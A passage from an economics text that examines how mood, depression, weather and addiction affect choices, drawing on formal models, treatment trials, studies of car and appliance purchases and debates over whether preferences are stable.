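Alexander prefers to divide motives into goals, which people endorse, and urges, which they would rather not have. This resembles Caplan's distinction between meta-preferences and preferences. But Caplan says almost everyone wishes they were less lazy or more patient, and that this doesn't make them ill, while Alexander says an urge can make people worse off by defeating their goals, and that it is reasonable to want treatment for it.

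A preference function that includes mood can describe much of this without a second layer of preferences. Suppose a person most prefers seeing friends while in good spirits, then staying in bed while low, and least prefers seeing friends while low. Tonight they are low and can't change that, so they stay in bed. They would press a button that lifted their mood. What Caplan calls their preference, staying in bed, is conditional on the low mood, and the wish to press the button comes from the same ranking.

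In 2015 Alexander described a machine that releases interferon, a hepatitis drug that can cause severe depression, into a person's blood. An antidote keeps them active until the supply runs out, and then they lie in bed all day. He asked whether staying in bed is a preference or a constraint caused by a shortage of antidote. Under the ranking above it is both, because their conditional preference is for bed and the missing antidote stops them from having a better evening.

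Demand for treatment is therefore evidence about how people rank moods. Alexander estimated that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients come by choice. Caplan asked whether anything would be different if they said that they were tired of their self-destructive preferences and wanted help. It wouldn't help us decide which description is right, because a person would seek treatment whether the aim was to recover lost pleasure, to make effort easier or to stop feeling miserable.

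Caplan also worried that if every unwelcome desire is a constraint, psychiatrists could call same-sex attraction an illness in a society that makes gay people miserable. Alexander accepts that what counts as a disease depends partly on values, for cancer as well as depression. An economist can leave that argument open, because calling a condition a disease doesn't show whether rewards, effort or expectations changed.

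### Three models of mood

Economists who model mood formally each put it in a different part of the model. Hermalin and Isen (2008), in *A Model of the Effect of Affect on Economic Decision Making*, put it in the utility function. A person's utility today depends on what they do today and on how happy they were in the previous period. Mood is therefore a good whose amount the person cannot choose today, but today's choices affect tomorrow's mood.

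Suppose an evening out is worth 12 to someone in good spirits and 4 to someone in low spirits, and the effort of going out subtracts 5. A person in a low mood who thinks only about tonight stays at home, because going out would leave them 1 worse off. But if going out tonight would put them in good spirits tomorrow, they should go, because going out again tomorrow would leave them 7 better off. A person who overlooks this stays at home, is still low tomorrow, and stays at home again. A low mood that began with one bad week can then continue for many more without any lasting change in their preference function.

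*Depression for Economists* (de Quidt and Haushofer, 2016) attributes the change in behaviour to beliefs instead. In its model, a shock makes a person pessimistic about the return to effort, so they work less. The model also allows them to sleep or eat either more or less than before, as depressed people do. They may sleep less if they slept mainly to be fit for work, since they now expect less return from work, or more if they enjoy sleep, since they expect to give up less by staying in bed. If the effects are strong enough, the person can fall into a poverty trap, in which low effort keeps them poor.

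The two models predict different responses to a pleasant surprise. If mood enters the utility function directly, a funny film or a small gift can change what someone chooses, even though it tells them nothing about their prospects. If low effort comes from pessimism, the person needs news about what their effort will achieve before they try harder. Someone who stays at home gets little such news, so a false belief can last a long time. The pessimist should also respond more to guaranteed pay than to a bonus of the same size, as in the table.

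In *Macroeconomics of Mental Health*, Abramson, Boerma and Tsyvinski (2024) model people with mental illness as having pessimistic expectations and losing part of their day to rumination, which means going over the same negative thoughts. As a result, these people work less, consume less, invest less in risky assets and go without treatment, which prolongs the illness.

Lost time is a literal budget constraint. If a person has 16 waking hours and loses 4 to rumination, they have a quarter less time for everything else. Someone who used to divide the day equally between work and other activities might now spend 6 hours on each instead of 8. They could still get to any single appointment under threat, so Caplan's test would miss this constraint as well, but a time-use diary might reveal it.

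The prediction about risky assets helps to distinguish this model from the others. Moving savings from shares to a bank account takes a few minutes, so having less time or finding effort harder gives a person little reason to do it. Pessimism about their own work also gives them little reason, because share prices don't depend on that work, but pessimism about returns in general would lead them to sell. Low mood might also make people dislike risk more, and an economist who sees only their savings couldn't tell this from pessimism. Asking people what return they expect on shares would help to separate the two.

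Columbia Business School reports that this model estimates the cost of mental illness to the American economy at $282 billion a year. The figure is derived from the model rather than measured directly, so it depends on the assumption that mental illness causes these losses through pessimism and rumination. If depressed people work less mainly because they find effort harder, a policy that corrected their expectations would recover less of the loss than the model implies.

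### Good moods and patience

Experimenters can change people's mood without changing their income. In *Happiness and Time Preference*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2011) randomly assigned students to watch a film clip that put them in a mildly good mood or a neutral clip. They then asked the students what sum today would be worth as much to them as a given payment later. Students in the better mood valued the later payments more highly, so they appeared more patient.

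Measured patience depends partly on how much a person needs money this week, but random assignment should have made the two groups equally short of cash on average, and the clip didn't change anyone's money, bills or free time. The result therefore favours models like Hermalin and Isen's, in which mood affects choices directly, over any explanation based on the budget. Pessimism about effort doesn't easily explain the result either, because the payments didn't depend on how hard the students worked.

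Cheerful students appeared more patient in the experiment, which doesn't fit every way of putting mood into the utility function. If a good mood made spending more enjoyable, as heat does for ice cream, cheerful students would value money today more and appear less patient. Perhaps cheerful people feel less need to spend today, which would make mood and spending substitutes, or perhaps they give more weight to the future.

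A third possibility is that they felt more confident about the future, including about receiving the later payment. That would be a change in belief, and choices between payment dates can't distinguish it from a change in patience. The experiment also doesn't show that depression makes people impatient. The clip cheered up students for a few minutes, whereas depression can mean months of low mood, and going from neutral to depressed may not have the opposite effect of going from neutral to cheerful.

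### What happens when treatment works

Treatment trials study the people the models are about, though a successful treatment may change several things at once. *Maternal Depression, Women's Empowerment, and Parental Investment* (Baranov, Bhalotra and colleagues, 2020) follows up a trial in rural Pakistan that offered psychotherapy to mothers depressed during pregnancy. The trial randomly assigned whole areas to therapy or a comparison group and included 903 women. Seven years after the therapy ended, the depression rate was 17% lower among women in the treated areas. These women also had more control over money and invested more time and money in their children, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

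A later model, in *The Macroeconomics of Intergenerational Mental Health Dynamics* (Abramson, Boerma and colleagues, 2026), would predict this. In the model, parents with mental illness expect less and lose time to rumination, so they invest less in their children's mental health. The increase in spending suggests that the Pakistani mothers gained more than free time. But a mother who controls more of the household's money can spend more on her children without changing her beliefs or how much she values their future. Enjoying their company more, or having less exhausting days, would also explain the extra time.

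Bhat, de Quidt and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on beliefs in *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes*. They followed up 775 depressed adults in India whom two earlier trials had randomly assigned to a short course of psychotherapy or to a comparison group. Four to five years later, the treated group was 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed. People in that group were also less likely to see themselves as failures and described themselves as more patient and altruistic.

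So far this fits the idea that depression consists partly of pessimistic beliefs. But participants also did an unfamiliar kind of work and received feedback on how they were doing. The feedback made people in the comparison group too optimistic, and therapy reduced this overconfidence. If untreated people had been staying away from work because they underestimated what they could achieve, therapy should have raised their expectations. However, a person can feel like a failure in general and still be overconfident about a particular task, so the finding counts only against a simple version of the pessimism model.

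Therapy did not increase employment or consumption in that study. Bhat and colleagues suggest that other constraints may have kept the participants, most of whom were women, out of work. If there are no suitable jobs nearby or her family objects to her working, a woman may stay at home after she recovers, whatever kept her there while she was depressed. The lack of change in employment is therefore weak evidence about how low mood affects behaviour.

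Medication may offer a cleaner test than therapy, because a pill doesn't teach people to question their beliefs or plan their week. In *The Economic Impact of Depression Treatment in India*, Angelucci and Bennett (2024) randomly assigned 1,000 depressed adults in the state of Karnataka to receive drug treatment, help with earning a living, both or neither. The combination reduced depression, and the benefit lasted after treatment ended. Drug treatment alone had a weaker effect that faded sooner. Angelucci and Bennett found no significant increase in earnings, consumption or investment in children's education and health.

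The drugs alone improved mood only slightly, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a full recovery. The combined treatment worked better, but its results are harder to interpret because help with earning a living can change both a person's budget and what they expect from work.

Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro (2020) studied 5,756 people in Kenya for *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program on Psychological and Economic Well-being*. A five-week therapy programme changed neither mental health nor economic outcomes a year later, so its results can't show how mood affects work. Cash transfers in the same study raised both consumption and psychological well-being. Since money can improve mood, a simple comparison of depressed people with others will partly pick up the effect of being poor.

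In *The Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Labor Market Outcomes in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Lund, Orkin and colleagues (2024) pooled trials and found that psychotherapy for common conditions such as depression had a modest positive effect on work. It improved a combined measure that includes employment, hours, job search and capacity to work by 0.16 standard deviations. In many of the trials, participants reported how many days in the past month they had been unable to work.

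The original dispute also applies to answers to that question. In a 2018 post for Econlib, Caplan remarked that "I can't come to your party" usually means that the speaker would rather do something else. He would read "unable to work" in the same way, while Alexander would take it as a report of how difficult working had become. A fall in the number of days people report being unable to work shows that treatment helped them to work, but it fits both readings.

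Researchers could learn more from a trial by offering treated and untreated participants a few days of simple work, and randomly paying some by results and others a fixed sum for turning up. If depression works through pessimism about effort, untreated people should turn up much more often for the fixed sum than for pay by results, and treatment should narrow the gap. If it works by making effort feel harder or through a general loss of pleasure, treatment should raise attendance under both kinds of pay. Researchers could also ask participants each morning how rewarding they expect the day to be, and each evening how rewarding and tiring it was. People for whom work has lost its value should report a dull day, while those who find effort harder should report a worthwhile but tiring one.

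## Coats, convertibles and air conditioners bought on the day's weather

Hot weather gives people a good reason to buy ice cream, because they eat it while they are hot. Sunshine is a much weaker reason to buy a convertible. If the owner will drive it, say, 3,000 times, today's sun can improve only one or two of those drives, and none if the car arrives next week. So if people buy more convertibles when the sun is out, complementarity between sunshine and open cars can't explain it. Their budgets can't explain it either, since the sun changes neither their income nor the price of the car. The best-known explanation is that shoppers misjudge how much they will enjoy the car in other weather.

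### Forecasts that lean towards the present

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) calls this error *projection bias*. People know which way their wants will change but underestimate by how much. Someone planning a summer holiday in midwinter, for example, may choose somewhere too hot.

In their model, a person's utility on any day is u(c, s), where c is what they consume and s is the state they are in, such as hot, hungry or in a good mood. A person in state s′ who tries to predict their utility in a future state s arrives at

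(1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

The first part is the utility they will get. The second part is the utility the same thing would give them in their present state. The number α runs from 0, for someone who predicts correctly, to 1, for someone who expects to go on wanting exactly what they want now. The function u includes the weather, as the ice cream buyer's does, and it stays the same from day to day while the person's prediction of their future utility varies.

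Suppose a convertible is worth 100 to a person if the weather is always sunny and 40 if it is always cloudy. The sun shines on 30% of days, so the car is worth 58 overall. Let α be 0.3, meaning that the person's predictions move 30% of the way toward today's valuation. On a sunny day, they value the cloudy days to come at 58 instead of 40, and the car seems worth 70.6. On a cloudy day, they value the sunny days to come at 82 instead of 100, and the car seems worth 52.6. At a price of 65, they buy only if they shop on a sunny day, and they would be better off not buying.

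The bias can also stop people from buying things they would enjoy. At a price of 55 the person should buy the car, but on a cloudy day they won't. The table shows how often each mistake happens if the weather on each visit to the dealer is independent of the last.

| Price | Better decision | Mistaken after one visit | Mistaken after ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Buy | 70% | 3% |
| 65 | Don't buy | 30% | 97% |

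Shoppers can come back tomorrow for something they wrongly passed up, but they usually can't undo a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore conclude that people with several chances to buy will own too many durable goods. They add that sellers have a reason to influence shoppers' moods and make buying quick.

Some of the best evidence for the bias comes from hunger, which every adult has felt thousands of times and should be able to predict. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack to receive at a set time the following week. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, instead of fruit.

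| | For late afternoon, when hungry | For just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose just after lunch | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues treat the 78% and the 26% as true preferences, because those workers chose in the same state in which they would eat. Hungry workers who chose for after lunch should then have picked the unhealthy snack 26% of the time. They picked it 42% of the time, so they underestimated the 52-point difference between the two states by 16 points. Workers who had just eaten underestimated it by 22 points when they chose for a hungry afternoon. If these shares changed in proportion to utility, α would be about 0.31 for the first group and 0.42 for the second. These are only rough estimates, since a small change in utility can change many people's choices or very few.

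A stronger craving produces the same pattern. Giordano and colleagues (2001) asked people in treatment for heroin addiction to choose between extra medication and extra cash at a visit five days later. Those who answered just before receiving their dose valued the extra medication almost twice as highly as those who answered just after.

### Sales that follow the weather

The largest study outside the laboratory, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), used data on more than 40 million American vehicle sales to examine how purchases changed when the weather was unusual. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, reports that people were more likely to buy a convertible in warm or sunny weather, a black vehicle in the cold and a four-wheel drive after a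 snowstorm. The earlier version also found that buyers paid more for a home with a swimming pool when it was hot.

According to NBER, total car sales fall when it snows, but sales of four-wheel drives fall by less, so their share rises. This result is weaker than it sounds, because some of the rise could come from a change in who reaches the dealer. If snow keeps most shoppers at home, those who still turn up may be people with steep driveways and long commutes who wanted a four-wheel drive anyway. Convertibles don't raise this doubt, though sunshine might bring out shoppers who are in the mood for one.

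*Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables* (Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024) uses the browsing and purchase records of 112,428 visitors to an Italian retailer's website between June and mid-October 2018, matched with the weather at each visitor's location. The main analysis compares the same person's visits on hotter and cooler days, after allowing for the week of the year. It covers the 48,076 people who used the site on more than one day.

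Each extra degree Celsius raised purchases of air conditioners by 6% to 7%. Among people who had looked at an air conditioner, the chance of buying one on a given day was 3.8%, and each extra degree added 0.23 percentage points. Each extra degree reduced purchases of tumble dryers by 3% to 6%. People also bought fewer dryers on windy days, when washing dries quickly outdoors, but wind had no effect on purchases of air conditioners. Temperature had no effect on purchases of refrigerators, dishwashers or washing machines.

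An air conditioner lasts about 15 years, so a shopper who is thinking clearly has little reason to care whether today is 29°C or 31°C. Yet people who bought air conditioners in hotter weather took less time to decide and looked at fewer models. Purchases also rose in hotter weather, but the increase was statistically significant only for the least efficient models. A shopper who buys in a heatwave may therefore pay higher electricity bills for years.

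### Ordinary reasons to buy on a hot day

Heat might only change *when* people buy. Someone who has meant to get an air conditioner since spring may finally order it on the first hot afternoon. Each extra sale on a hot day would then mean one fewer sale later. Bonan and colleagues tested whether high temperatures over the previous 15 days reduced sales today. They found no consistent effect and concluded that hot days cause additional purchases as well as changing the timing of others. But a 15-day window could not detect a purchase that a hot day in June brought forward from late July, let alone from the following summer. Busse and colleagues, who had seven years of data, used a 60-day window.

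Convenience is easier to rule out. If people bought more air conditioners on hot days because they were indoors shopping online, they should have bought more of everything, but they bought fewer dryers and didn't buy more refrigerators. Discounts don't explain the pattern either, because the price rose by about €4 for each extra degree among the 22 air conditioners whose 2018 prices Bonan and colleagues could trace.

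Another possibility is that people need to cool down at once and don't much care about the next 15 years. Such urgent need should raise sales of portable models most, because they work as soon as they arrive, while most other air conditioners need a fitter, which can take weeks. Bonan and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds. But a unit ordered in June and fitted three weeks later can still be used for most of the summer, so the test doesn't rule out that people buy with this summer in mind.

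Learning is harder to rule out. A person who has never owned an air conditioner may discover on a hot night that a fan isn't enough, and that will remain true after the weather cools. Bonan and colleagues argued that such learning should matter most in regions where few people have air conditioning, and that heat raised sales even in the regions where air conditioning is most common, which shows that learning doesn't explain the whole effect. Yet the estimated effect was larger where air conditioning was less common, as the learning explanation predicts. The dryers are better evidence on this point, because few adults still have to learn that washing dries slowly on a still, cool day.

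Bonan and colleagues found that shoppers turned towards less efficient air conditioners on hot days. If shoppers had taken the heat as a sign of a warming climate, or mistakenly expected it to last, they would have expected to run the air conditioner more and so should have given *more* weight to its running costs. Bonan and colleagues therefore infer that people misjudge how much they will value cool air in future weather, not how hot that weather will be. This inference needs some caution because they had no records of which models were in stock, and efficient ones may sell out first in a heatwave. In an American study, He and colleagues (2022) found instead that uncomfortable temperatures made buyers *more* likely to choose an efficient model. Bonan and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the American purchases took place in physical shops and three quarters of them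 were of efficient models to begin with.

That leaves *salience*, the tendency of striking or surprising things to draw attention away from everything else. On a hot day, buyers notice an air conditioner's cooling power and easily overlook its energy label. This would explain the quick searches and the inefficient purchases, and Bonan and colleagues prefer this explanation. They follow a theory by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) that treats projection bias as one result of salience, so they consider the debate between the two redundant.

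The two ideas can still make different predictions. If the problem is attention, a shopper who stops to think about an ordinary October day should give a sensible valuation, whereas one with projection bias would still get it wrong. The snack experiment slightly favours projection bias, because workers were told when they would receive the food and their present hunger still influenced them. But nobody asked them to think about how hungry they would be at that time. A retailer could test this by asking a random half of its customers, on hot days, how many days a year they expect to use the air conditioner and how much they would pay for each day of use.

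Buchheim and Kolaska studied advance online orders for an outdoor cinema, where buyers have unusually little reason to care about today's weather. Each ticket is valid only for one particular show, so today's sunshine doesn't make a film next week more pleasant, and a ticket can't meet an urgent need today. Bonan and colleagues list this work among the studies in which the weather on the day affected what people bought. Sunshine might still remind people that the cinema exists, which would be an effect on attention and needn't involve any mistake about how enjoyable the film will be.

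### Why a returned coat is better evidence

These sales studies show that the weather affects what people buy, but not whether buyers later thought the purchase was a good idea. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) comes closer to showing this, because it uses catalogue orders for cold-weather items, which customers could return. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher.

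This effect is small. If customers normally returned 15 of every 100 items, a rise of 3.95% would bring the number to about 15.6. The result matters because most explanations for higher sales that don't involve a mistake by the customer don't predict more returns. A customer who orders a coat today instead of next week gets the same coat and has the same use for it. A customer who learned from the cold that their old coat is too thin should be surer of the purchase, and so less likely to return the new one. But a customer with projection bias ordered because winter seemed worse than it usually is, and may change their mind on a milder day.

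Two other explanations also predict more returns of coats ordered on cold days. One is salience, since a coat's warmth stands out less once the weather improves. The other is that cold days may keep people at home browsing, where some order things they only half want and later return them, without having made any mistake about the future. The weather on the day the parcel arrives could help separate projection bias from idle browsing. Under projection bias, a cold day should make the coat seem more valuable and reduce returns, whereas idle browsing on the order date gives no reason to expect this. But cold weather on arrival might also reduce returns because customers put the coat straight on and can then no longer send it back.

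When weather alone changes a person's mind, buying and returning can't both be right, but you can't tell from a record of purchases and returns which was wrong. In the convertible example, the car is really worth 58 to the buyer. Suppose it costs 55 and the dealer offers refunds. The person is right to buy it on a sunny day. The next day is cloudy, the car seems worth only 52.6, and they mistakenly return it. If the price were 65, the purchase would be the mistake and the return would correct it.

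The same difficulty applies to laws that give buyers a few days to cancel certain purchases. Loewenstein and colleagues see these cooling-off laws as protection against projection bias, and note that they also discourage salespeople from stirring up short-lived enthusiasm. If each day has a 70% chance of being cloudy, someone who buys on a sunny day and has three days to reconsider will almost certainly see a cloudy one. Cancelling that day spares them a bad purchase if the price is 65, but if it is 55 they may cancel a good one. A waiting period helps most if people use it to recall different kinds of weather rather than going by how they feel on the last day.

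### Choosing which choices to believe

If a person chooses one thing on a sunny day and another on a cloudy one, an economist who wants to say what is good for them has to decide which choice counts, or whether both do.

One answer is to trust people when they are calm. It draws on George Loewenstein's work from the 1990s on *visceral states* such as hunger, thirst, pain, fear, sexual arousal and drug craving. These states feel good or bad in themselves, and they also make people want particular things more, as thirst makes them want water. Loewenstein argued that a strong visceral state can crowd out a person's other aims. He also described a *hot–cold empathy gap*, in which calm people underestimate how much a heated state will affect their behaviour.

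The second part of his account undermines the idea that calm people choose best. The office workers who had just eaten were calm, but they were worse at predicting what they would want on a hungry afternoon than the hungry workers were at predicting what they would want after lunch. Loewenstein and colleagues give a more serious example. Slevin and colleagues (1988) asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, and only 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. An economist who trusted only calm choices would side with the healthy respondents, even though the people with cancer were much closer to the situation in question. Loewenstein and colleagues think the natural interpretation is that a day of life becomes more valuable as death approaches, and that healthy people fail to foresee this.

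That casts doubt on living wills, in which healthy people decide how doctors should treat them if they become too ill to choose. A sick person's view can also change. Among 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care, the will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. A doctor therefore has reason to ask a patient about an irreversible decision on several days.

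The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a more general approach that doesn't depend on calmness. They distinguish the features of the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are circumstances that affect what a person chooses but should not affect how we evaluate the choice. A standard example is the order of dishes on a menu. If a diner picks whichever of soup and salad is listed first, the order is an ancillary condition, because it affects the choice without changing how either dish tastes. Under this approach, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

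Temperature can be a feature of the option or an ancillary condition, depending on whether it will still be there when the person gets what they chose. For someone who buys an ice cream to eat now, the heat is a feature, since eating ice cream at 30°C is a different experience from eating it at 10°C. Buying three on a hot day and one on a cool day are therefore consistent choices. For someone who buys a convertible, the weather on the days they will drive it is a feature, and the weather on the day they sign the contract is an ancillary condition. A hot night in Indonesia is also an ancillary condition when someone chooses between a payment today and a larger one years later. In the Nairobi experiment the heat was arguably a feature, because students who destroyed a partner's vouchers felt whatever satisfaction it gave them while they were still in the hot room.

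For the convertible, the approach gives a clear answer at some prices. Below 52.6 the person buys in any weather, so they are better off with the car. Above 70.6 they never buy, so they are better off without it. Between those prices their choice depends on the weather, and the approach doesn't rank the two options, even though the right decision changes within that range, at 58.

The main objection is that the economist has to decide where to draw the line between an option's features and the circumstances of the choice, and can't work this out from the choices alone. Nearly any circumstance can become a feature if the option is described in enough detail. Someone could insist that "a convertible bought in the sun" and "a convertible bought under cloud" are different goods, and that people simply prefer the first. Then there is no conflict between the choices, every purchase is correct by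 definition, and the sunny-day buyer who pays 65 has got what they wanted. An official who dislikes a choice can just as conveniently move the line the other way and blame the choice on the person's mood.

A defender can reply that the description has consequences after the purchase. If a convertible bought in the sun is a different good, its owner should enjoy it more for years than the owner of an identical car bought under cloud. Researchers can ask both owners how much they enjoy the car, count how often each puts the roof down and see who sells first. Few people would expect them to find a difference. The reply works less well for moods and illnesses, which can last as long as the thing the person chose and change how it feels to have it, as cancer would throughout the patient's three extra months.

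Evidence that some of the choices rest on a mistake can also narrow the gap between 52.6 and 70.6. An economist could ask the sunny-day shopper how much they expect to enjoy the car on a cloudy day, then ask how much they are enjoying it when they drive it under cloud. If they predicted 58 and report 40, the economist has a reason to correct the sunny-day choice. Similar questions would correct the cloudy-day choice. This method relies on reported enjoyment as well as choices, so it requires people to report enjoyment on a consistent scale.

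Nobody has published such a comparison for the Italian air conditioners, and Bonan and colleagues had no data on returns. Some of the extra purchases on hot days may not need correcting. A person with projection bias undervalues an air conditioner on a cool day for the same reason that they overvalue it on a hot one, so some hot-day buyers may have been right to buy one in April but did not do so until it was hot. Choosing an inefficient model is harder to defend, because the buyer will pay for its electricity every later summer, at a price that today's temperature doesn't affect.

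## Smoking, and whether stable preferences can be refuted

A person who starts smoking often comes to smoke more, even if cigarettes get no cheaper and the person gets no richer. Most people would say the smoker has acquired a taste for tobacco. Stigler and Becker argued that tastes can stay fixed even here, because past smoking changes how much a person must smoke now to get the same enjoyment. But if fixed preferences are compatible with addiction, it is hard to see what behaviour could refute them.

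### How past use changes the cost of enjoyment

Stigler and Becker began with the economist Alfred Marshall's claim that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They supposed instead that the person wants musical appreciation, and produces it from listening time and *consumption capital*, a stock of skill and knowledge built up by earlier listening. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of each hour, so its shadow price is lower for them and they want more of it.

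Heroin has the opposite effect on the stock of capital. The person wants euphoria, and each dose depletes the capital that makes later doses effective. Euphoria gets more expensive with use, so the person settles for less of it, but they may still take more heroin because each dose now produces less euphoria.

As with relief from the heat, whether use grows depends on how strongly demand for the enjoyment responds to its cost. Let one unit of input (an hour of listening or a dose) produce g units of enjoyment, and let p be the price of the input, so that enjoyment costs p/g a unit. Suppose the person wants 10·(p/g)^(−ε) units of enjoyment, where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which they cut back when the cost rises by 1%. They then use

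x = 10·p^(−ε)·g^(ε−1)

units of input. If ε is above 1, use rises as g rises. If ε is below 1, use rises as g *falls*. The table starts from a price of 1.

| | ε | g, before and after exposure | Input used | Enjoyment | Effect on use if the price then doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 1, then 2 | 10, then 20 | 10, then 40 | Falls by 75% |
| Heroin | 0.5 | 1, then ¼ | 10, then 20 | 10, then 5 | Falls by 29% |

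Both habits double in the example, but they respond very differently to price. When the price doubles, the heroin user spends 41% more, while the listener spends half as much. Stigler and Becker therefore reversed the usual explanation of why addicts respond so little to price. On their account, heroin use grows with exposure and becomes an addiction because demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost. They expected that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or imprisoning its dealers, would mainly take money from addicts.

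The formula leaves out foresight. Someone who looks ahead counts the effect of today's use on tomorrow's costs. Heroin then costs more than its street price, and music costs less than the time spent listening, so they may avoid heroin altogether. Stigler and Becker concluded that a person who correctly foresaw the consequences and took heroin anyway would be worse off if someone stopped them.

Critics found this hard to reconcile with addicts who check themselves into clinics. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs 2016), a survey of theories of preference change, reports Becker's later reply that such people had taken a gamble. They didn't know how addicted further use would make them, and they can regret the result of a gamble that was reasonable when they took it. If Becker is right, some users should also have become less addicted than they had feared.

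Older estimates in *Addicted to Nicotine* fit the account of harmful addiction. A 10% rise in price reduces adults' demand for cigarettes by about 4%, and a permanent rise has about twice as much effect in the long run as in the short run. Stigler and Becker's mechanism can explain why the effect grows over time. As smokers cut down, their stock recovers, so each cigarette has a stronger effect and they need fewer.

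But demand for salt is also insensitive to price, and salt isn't considered addictive. A theory in which smoking strengthens the *taste* for smoking also predicts that a price rise will have a larger effect in the long run, because people who smoke less this year will want less next year. Jacobs cites a 1981 proof by Spinnewyn that Stigler and Becker's approach is equivalent to a model in which past consumption enters the utility function directly and people foresee this. Price responses can therefore show whether past smoking affects current smoking, but not whether it does so through cost or through taste.

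### A theory that fits everything

As Jacobs points out, other things are never exactly equal. When someone's behaviour changes, an economist can always find a circumstance that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function. If none was recorded, the economist can suppose that an unrecorded one changed. Consumption capital is convenient for this because nobody observes it. Jacobs quotes the economist Cowen, who saw little difference between assuming that listening changes how much relaxation music produces and assuming that it changes the taste for music. Another economist, Sobel, objected that the modeller is free to choose the amount of capital, the production function and even the commodities. Jacobs concludes that the theory is "practically irrefutable" and is therefore no improvement on saying that tastes change arbitrarily.

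At the extreme, an economist can include the date in the function. If a person smokes 20 cigarettes on Monday, 3 on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday, with the same income and at the same price, a single, unchanging function of cigarettes and the date can make each number the best choice on its day. Like a separate ice cream coefficient for each day, this function fits every past purchase but predicts nothing about tomorrow.

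Stigler and Becker defended the assumption of stable preferences by arguing that tastes allow an economist "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on prices must fit the rule that people buy less of what becomes more expensive. But that rule restricts explanations based on shadow prices only if someone measures those prices independently of purchases.

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, reject the claim that no rival approach is as general as the stable model. A model in which preferences can change usually includes the stable model as a special case, in which case it is at least as general. They grant that the stable model can be simpler, but think that adding hidden commodities such as euphoria can cancel that advantage. They also point out that heroin acts directly on the brain, where a person's preferences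 presumably reside. The heroin argument is only partly convincing, because one effect of the drug is tolerance, in which the same dose does less, and Stigler and Becker describe exactly that. Craving, however, looks more like a change in what the person wants.

A better reply to the charge of irrefutability is that a fixed function does restrict behaviour once the economist has said in advance what goes into it. Suppose the economist commits to a function in which a person's smoking depends only on price, income and how much they smoked over the previous year. Take someone who smoked 20 cigarettes a day throughout 1984 and again throughout 1995. If price and income are the same in 1985 and 1996, they should smoke the same amount in both years. If they smoke 20 a day in 1985 and 8 in 1996, their behaviour refutes every function of that kind.

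The economist could then add another variable to the function, such as health news. But the variable helps only if it can recur or varies between people, and can be measured without looking at purchases. The date fails the first requirement, and an unmeasured stock of consumption capital fails the second.

Models of habit show that such commitments can turn out to be false. In a typical model, utility depends on current consumption and on a weighted sum of past consumption, with recent consumption counting most. Jacobs lists studies that found this pattern in household data from several countries, and two that did not (Dynan 2000; Meghir and Weber 1996). In *Consumer Demand under Price Uncertainty*, Coppejans, Gilleskie and colleagues derived the less obvious prediction that uncertainty about future prices should reduce smoking among people who look ahead. A likely reason is that someone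 who forms a habit now will have to pay for it later at an unknown price. An economist who assumes only that the taste for tobacco differs from year to year has no reason to expect this effect.

### When two outcomes count as different

Economists can also make a theory safe from refutation by describing the options more finely. Amartya Sen discussed a guest who takes a biscuit when there are plenty but leaves the last one on the plate. The guest's preference between a biscuit and no biscuit has reversed, but the inconsistency disappears if "a biscuit" and "the last biscuit" count as different outcomes. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines the same tea when the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because he has learned something about the acquaintance.

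Those distinctions seem fair, but distinguishing "a cigarette on Monday" from "a cigarette on Tuesday" seems like a trick. A polite person has a reason not to take the last biscuit, because doing so would deprive someone else, whereas the name of the day gives nobody a reason to smoke. A real reason should also affect other choices. Sen described a person who would never choose the biggest slice of cake but is happy when someone makes them take it. Likewise, a guest who leaves the last biscuit out of politeness should be glad to eat it if the host insists.

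The economist Ken Binmore set a different limit, which he called the Aesop principle, after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach must be sour. As Strohmaier and Messerli report it, a person's preferences, beliefs and view of what is feasible should be independent of one another. Under this principle, a change in price can't change how a person ranks the options. If people could want cigarettes less just because they cost more, an economist could attribute any response to a price to a change in what people want. Economists test whether a ranking is stable by comparing choices made at different prices, and that test would then be pointless.

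### Purchases that no single ranking explains

Suppose an economist claims that one ranking of tobacco and other goods explains what a person buys in two different years, and that the person always wants more tobacco and more of the other goods.

| | Price of tobacco | Price of other goods | Tobacco bought | Other goods bought | Total spent | Cost of the other year's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
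| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 14 |

In year 1 the person could have bought the year 2 basket for the same 10, so the year 1 basket is at least as good. In year 2 they could have bought the year 1 basket for 14 and had 4 left, enough for two more units of other goods. They turned down that larger basket, so the year 2 basket must be strictly better than the year 1 basket. No ranking can satisfy both conditions, so the purchases fail GARP, the standard test of revealed preference.

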